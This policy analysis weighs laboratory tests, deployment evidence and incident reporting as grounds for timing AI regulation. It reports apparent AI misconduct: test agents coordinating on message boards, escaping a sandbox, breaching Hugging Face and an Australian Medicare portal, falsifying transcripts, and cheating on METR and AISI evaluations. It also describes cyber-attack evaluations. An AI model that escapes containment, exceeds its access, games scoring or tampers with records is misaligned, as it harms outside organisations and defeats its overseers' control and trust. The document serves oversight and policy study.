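|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The regulator does not know how optimistic the developer is | A limited release with public results | A maximum test size, then permission or withdrawal | Number of users and the harm in the test |
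| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The regulator does not know what the developer has learned | Scaling up and the passage of time | A limit on scale that moves with public evidence | Scale |
| Gan | Nobody knows how productive safety research is | Safety research | An early pause, unless research improves and old knowledge fades | Use of computing power, or the monthly risk itself if there is a ceiling |

Counting users is the easiest of these tasks and estimating the monthly risk of catastrophe is by far the hardest, so a limited release is the most practical of the three rules for products that a company hosts itself. A limited release is a poor choice for a system that could cause a catastrophe during the test or before any release. In those cases regulators would have to limit development, and they would need access to computing records and internal test results.

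A government also needs these powers before the developer expands. In the two-stage rule example, if the regulator has no authority until the second period and can then only order a withdrawal, the developer sells to everyone in the first period. This lowers the expected value to society from 0.12 to −0.06. In the speed-limit example, where evidence arrives with 50% probability at any scale, a developer without a limit goes straight to full scale. Any evidence then comes too late to help, and society gets 0.19 instead of 0.36.

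## Evidence from laboratory tests and controlled trials

In the example built on Gans's model, waiting for laboratory tests is better than full deployment only if λ, the laboratory's chance of finding a real harm, is above about 0.75. Nobody has measured λ, and it probably differs greatly between harms. Recent experiments on biology, hacking and persuasion give some idea of its size, because in each, researchers looked for a dangerous ability before the public encountered it.

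### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help untrained people make biological weapons. The models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't cover handling cells and instruments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

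Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group any laboratory methods beyond safety. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

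The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

The models may still have helped a little. Of the group with the models, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with the models succeeded. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter fewer successes) to 2.62 (more than twice as many).

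### What a null result can establish

A null result is informative only if the trial would probably have detected a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with the models to finish the central tasks. At those rates, 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people finished. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

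This chance of detection corresponds to λ. The table starts from a 30% probability that the models help novices by the stated amount and uses Bayes' rule to update it after a null result. It then gives the value of waiting for such a trial in Gans's example, where full deployment is worth 0.43. Like his model, the table leaves out false alarms.

| True effect of the models on the odds of success | Chance of detecting it | Probability of that effect after a null result | Value of waiting for the trial |
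|---|---|---|---|
| About three times higher, at the success rates the researchers expected | 0.90 | 4% | 0.55 |
| Three times higher, at the success rate they saw | 0.73 | 10% | 0.41 |
| Twice as high, at the success rate they saw | 0.36 | 22% | 0.11 |

A trial as sensitive as the planned one would have made waiting better than deploying. With the actual trial, deploying would still have been better, by a small margin for a threefold effect and a large margin for a twofold effect. This comparison is rough because help for novices is only one factor in a biological attack.

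The trial gives stronger evidence against a very large effect. The results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Hong and colleagues point out that even this may not be the worst case. More practised users with better software might get much more out of the same models, although a real attempt would also be harder, because the trial's participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

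The models also changed quickly. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

How much this matters depends on why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. If that was the main obstacle, the result should hold for newer models too. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the 2025 models also often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so this second obstacle is shrinking. Only another trial could show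 whether better advice would make novices succeed more often in the lab.

If there is an even chance that the 2025 result still applies to current models, the effective chance of detection falls from 36% to 18%. In Gans's example, waiting for laboratory results has no value when λ is below about 22%.

### A simulated attack on a company network

A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one, because one success shows that a system can do something. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.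 It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within about a month, a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

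The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally capable versions would show a rise at least that large almost one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. Whether an attempt fails also depends on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit.

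The simulated networks were easy targets because the attacker started with access, nobody defended them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The damage outside the laboratory also depends on who gets such a model, whom they attack and how quickly defenders use similar models to find and repair weaknesses. Laboratory tests are thus quite likely to show whether a model can carry out a long attack on a weak network, but much less likely to show whether successful attacks will become more common. Testers also cannot always contain the danger. In one AISI cyber test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

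AISI's work also gives a rough idea of how much time a laboratory warning gives. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a test finds a worrying ability in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw, anyone may therefore be able to download a similar model less than a year later. AISI cautions, however, that open-weight models may not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By comparison, the FAA expected to need about five years to write a rule for spaceflight.

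### When models outgrow the tests

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives only "at least 16 hours", with a wide margin of error, because METR does not trust its current tasks to measure anything longer.

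METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those cases.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
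| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

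The trend in time horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Estimates for individual models also changed when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

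Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These tests give a regulator good evidence that abilities are growing quickly, but they are a poor basis for a legal threshold, such as a speed limit that takes effect when a model's horizon passes a certain number of hours.

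AISI has run into the same difficulty with its shorter hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep its measurements comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

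METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, which takes longer than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

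Some critics think the older tests already overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google and argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. Part of the gap may arise because the companies and METR measure different kinds of work. Naam's comparison is still consistent with the biology trial, in which good scores on written tests did not lead to many more successes in the laboratory.

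### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion suits controlled trials well because researchers can measure the outcome directly and recruit thousands of people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 online participants. In three of their four experiments, each participant discussed a UK policy with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the shift with that after a chat about a neutral topic.

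The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. Their lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, had prepared and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

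Because the researchers controlled the conditions, they could also look for the cause of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Ordinary use would probably not reveal any of this, because nobody would slow the AI down for comparison.

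The effect on society is much less certain. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect on donations had disappeared. Participants in the original experiments were paid to take part for about 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. But people who talk to chatbots every week might be persuaded repeatedly, which the experiments did not test. Gans expects laboratories to miss slow, widespread effects of this kind.

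### Who pays for the tests

Each of these studies needed funding. AISI, which the UK government funds, built the simulated networks and supported the persuasion experiments. The biology trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design.

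This learning is active for the UK, whose government pays for tests to get the information. A government that funds no tests and reads the published results learns passively, and cannot choose which harms researchers study or how soon they report. METR warns that because its capacity is limited, it sometimes measures a model long after release, or not at all.

Testers also need access to the models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

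Companies may soon pay for a larger share of such work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' money might raise λ well above what public funding alone would achieve. But a government that delays rules in the hope of laboratory evidence would then depend partly on continued funding from companies it may later regulate.

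## Evidence from AI systems in use

Laboratory tests check for harms that somebody has already thought of. AI systems in use also cause harms that nobody was looking for, and people learn from these only if they notice them and can tell what caused them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. The agents' owner identified them within nine days. Economists have spent much longer studying whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people, and they still disagree.

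### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI published a technical report describing the sequence of events.

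| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared software server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and write files to Hugging Face. Around then, an OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
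| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible, and tells the public the next day |
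| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's data sets, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

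The motive took longer to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the message board. They did not simply submit these answers, because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

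Part of the cause is clearer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings for shortcuts, and that this behaviour had become more common during training.

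### What the tests had missed

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, a model had completed a long attack when nobody was defending. The July intrusion showed that agents could also get into a real company's working systems. The intrusion is weaker evidence about well-defended companies, because the agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the internet.

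ExploitGym was also not designed to measure cooperation, but the agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. METR thinks that even a single long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the results. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown this, even if the test measured that agent's skill well.

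CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI writes that the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it is judging its own new system with hindsight.

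OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's disclosure, not by watching its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Identifying the attacker thus took records from both companies.

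The investigations leave important questions open. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the earlier incidents in training, how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The researchers could not run the research model themselves, and they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 long transcripts. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

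The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained results that an agent had falsified, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its own monitors read. If both findings are right, investigators need to know which copy of a record they have.

In a few weeks, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, cut most of its research systems off from the internet, and extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a danger within another 30 minutes. But the changes bind only OpenAI, which can reverse them, and METR did not assess them.

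### Harm from the test itself

OpenAI had not released the research model, so what people learned from it counts as laboratory learning. But the harm fell on an outside company, as it would in deployment. The learning was also passive in the most important respect, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how well its models could hack and learned about their cooperation by accident.

Other tests have harmed outsiders too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it happened. The UK institute has also had agents act against real people, which suggests that the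 problem is not confined to companies.

These cases weaken the assumption that laboratory tests hurt nobody, which the value of waiting for their results partly depends on. In the example built on Gans's model, waiting is worth 0.55 if the laboratory finds a real harm nine times out of ten, while full deployment is worth 0.43. If testing a dangerous system does as much damage as releasing it to a share s of the public, waiting is worth 0.55 − 1.2s, and is no better than full deployment once s reaches about one-tenth. The July attack surely did far less damage than that. A more capable system might do much more if it escaped from a test, and one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

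A government that delays public release while development continues is therefore still exposed to this kind of harm. A rule that applies only when a company launches a product would not have covered the research model.

The incident is weaker evidence about products that people already use. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. These preliminary results suggest that customers could have used related models for a long time without seeing similar behavior.

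### Young workers in exposed jobs

The possible effect of AI on employment is much harder to trace because it has no single victim and no log records it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

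By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

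Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Some of their results suggest that AI contributed to the declines, which are concentrated in occupations where people use it to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. The gap is also widest in the states where people use AI most, though those states may differ in other ways.

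*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a different explanation, that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms that adopt it have less reason to hire them. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires when analysed separately. When the two were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

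The timing gives this explanation some support. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made a rough estimate that remote work explains about 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to Moneywise's *NY Fed research finds you're more likely to get a remote job*. Even if that figure is right, AI could account for part of the remaining 36%.

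But remote work cannot fully explain the payroll figures. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks mostly cannot work from home, yet language models can help with much of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs that people cannot do remotely. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by the worker's age.

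Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who were about to start work. In the payroll records that go back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18% relative to the least exposed. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9%. In one version of the analysis that also allows for interest rates and remote work, the fall is about 5%, and the margin of error is too wide to distinguish it from zero. None of these figures is clearly right, because language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge that schools teach, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI.

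The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the main cause of rising unemployment among young graduates, since unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where few workers have degrees, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed.

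The size of the national gap is also unclear. In the payroll sample, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 13 points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the gap was only about two points and may have been zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms but different results for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for some of the difference.

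### Why more use has not settled the cause

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. Nearly half of US workers now use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, yet economists still can't say how much of the gap it caused. One reason is that AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler put the correlation between the two kinds of exposure at 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings of occupations. In a simple statistical model, a correlation that high makes the estimate of each effect about 1.6 times as uncertain, so a researcher needs about 2.5 times as much data for the same precision. Wider use of AI does not make the two effects easier to separate if it spreads through the same occupations.

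If AI's effect kept growing while remote work stayed constant, that could help tell the two apart. The widening of the gap from 15% to 19% is some evidence of this, particularly as interest rates had peaked well before. But firms may take years to adjust their hiring to remote work, which would produce a similar trend.

Very wide use can make the cause harder to find. Researchers usually estimate an effect by comparing people who use a technology with people who do not, and the comparison is most precise when the two groups are the same size. At 95% adoption, so few non-users are left that a study needs more than five times as many people as at 50% to be equally precise. Those non-users are probably also unusual in other ways. For effects of this kind, the evidence first improves as use grows and then gets worse, contrary to Gans's assumption.

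His assumption fits sudden events better. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, and those allowed to work longer were more likely to find the message board. More running time did make the harm more likely to appear, but people still had to notice and trace it.

| | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Employment of young workers |
|---|---|---|
| When it began | 11 July 2026 | Late 2022 or earlier |
| First public evidence | Five days later | Almost three years later, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first version |
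| Who or what caused it | OpenAI's agents, identified after nine days | Disputed |
| What investigators can examine | Messages and records of individual agents | Differences between occupations |
| What remains unclear | The motive, and how training produced the behaviour | Whether AI caused most, some or little of the gap |

### Why silence is weak evidence

In Gans's model, a period with no reported harm is reassuring, but this holds only if somebody is measuring harm. Let x be the level of use, and let m be the chance that somebody would record a harm that had appeared and trace it to AI. The chance of discovery is then mx instead of x. The table shows how much a period with no reported harm lowers an initial 30% probability of harm.

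| Chance that somebody would record and trace the harm | After a quiet period at half use | After a quiet period at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 24% | 18% |
| 20% | 28% | 26% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |

If nobody is measuring harm, the absence of reports is not evidence of safety, even at full use. A period without reported harm is more reassuring at half use with a 50% chance of detecting harm than at full use with a 20% chance. Better measurement can therefore be more informative than wider use, and it does not expose more people to the harm.

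Agents had been writing to Hugging Face without permission since 26 May, before the July attack, but the public did not learn of this earlier activity until August. In June, an outsider counting reported incidents would have found none and taken that as a good sign.

Employment records are better, since governments and payroll companies already collect them, but they don't show which firms use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, because their data contain no names to match with information on AI use. Lambert and Schindler describe a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Two years may be too short for effects to appear, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. Still, a government that linked its own records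 in this way while many firms had yet to adopt AI would probably learn more about whether AI was causing changes in employment than one that waited for use to spread.

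## What developers learn and what regulators are told

Evidence that AI caused a harm can change a rule only if it reaches the government. Developers run most of the tests on advanced AI systems and keep most of the records, so they often learn about a danger first. What they learn makes delaying regulation worthwhile for the public only if they tell the government in time.

In the invented example, regulating now costs 40 and waiting costs 50 − 20q, where q is the chance that conclusive evidence reaches the government. Suppose q = f × t, where f is the chance that the developer finds out the truth and t is the chance that it then tells the government in time. If f is 0.8 and t is 0.5, q is 0.4 and waiting costs 42, so the government should regulate now even though the developer will probably learn the answer. If a reporting duty raises t to 0.9, q is 0.72 and waiting costs 35.6, which is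 less than regulating now. A reporting duty that costs little can therefore justify delaying a more expensive rule on AI itself.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the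 agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while searching old test and training runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company waited another 29 days before contacting anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

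During those weeks, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after a news report about a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). On 5 September it said that such incidents called for more transparency, but it had still not told Australia about Medicare.

The notice finally arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, as an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it the next afternoon. They took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and switch off the portal. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

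| Stage | Dates | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in, and OpenAI later documents it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring agents while they run |
| OpenAI decides whom to tell, and when | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline |
| Officials read the email, confirm the flaw and close the portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 | A dedicated contact with trained staff |
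| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 | A duty to pass reports on within government |
| The government tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 | A rule on publication |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that stage. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" by the Australian government without the email. He also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

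A government may also learn of a breach before the public does. On 18 September, a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach on its own, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Officials may have good reason to keep a breach quiet for a short time, such as to repair the flaw, but outside researchers can't learn from it until it is made public.

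### What companies publish by choice

Developers already publish more than any law requires. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic also publishes risk reports and an estimate of the share of its AI research that its models lead. These documents contain evidence that outsiders could not produce, because only the developer can see its unreleased models and its staff's work.

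The developer, however, decides what to measure and when to publish the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an older example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so other developers and researchers could not learn from them.

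After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and reported finding none. That result is reassuring if the search was good, but the Australian inquiry had only the company's own account of it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the law at the time let them decide whether to notify anyone, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). They said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

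### What the law requires them to report

Several governments have begun to replace that discretion with legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

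The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that it classes as carrying systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds exact deadlines.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": mainly death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes one materially more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent |
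| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, AI Act | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
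| Australia, planned | Misaligned behaviour (actions the developer did not intend) and cyber incidents | Not yet set | The federal government |

The Medicare incident probably would not have triggered New York's or California's reporting duty, because the agent injured nobody and nothing suggests that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. If those duties had applied, counting from 12 August, New York's deadline would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and California's by 14. The European code has a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. That limit would have brought the notice forward by 24 days if the Medicare breach counted as serious, but Australian officials had rated its impact as low.

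The trigger for a report therefore matters more here than its deadline. The Medicare breach was useful evidence because it did little harm while showing that an agent would break into a government system to answer a research question. A duty to report only after serious harm cannot give regulators this kind of early warning.

Australia has drawn a similar conclusion. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that asks the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of misaligned behaviour, and another that covers near misses. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. A broad reporting requirement would bring in many trivial reports,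 though, and somebody would have to sort them.

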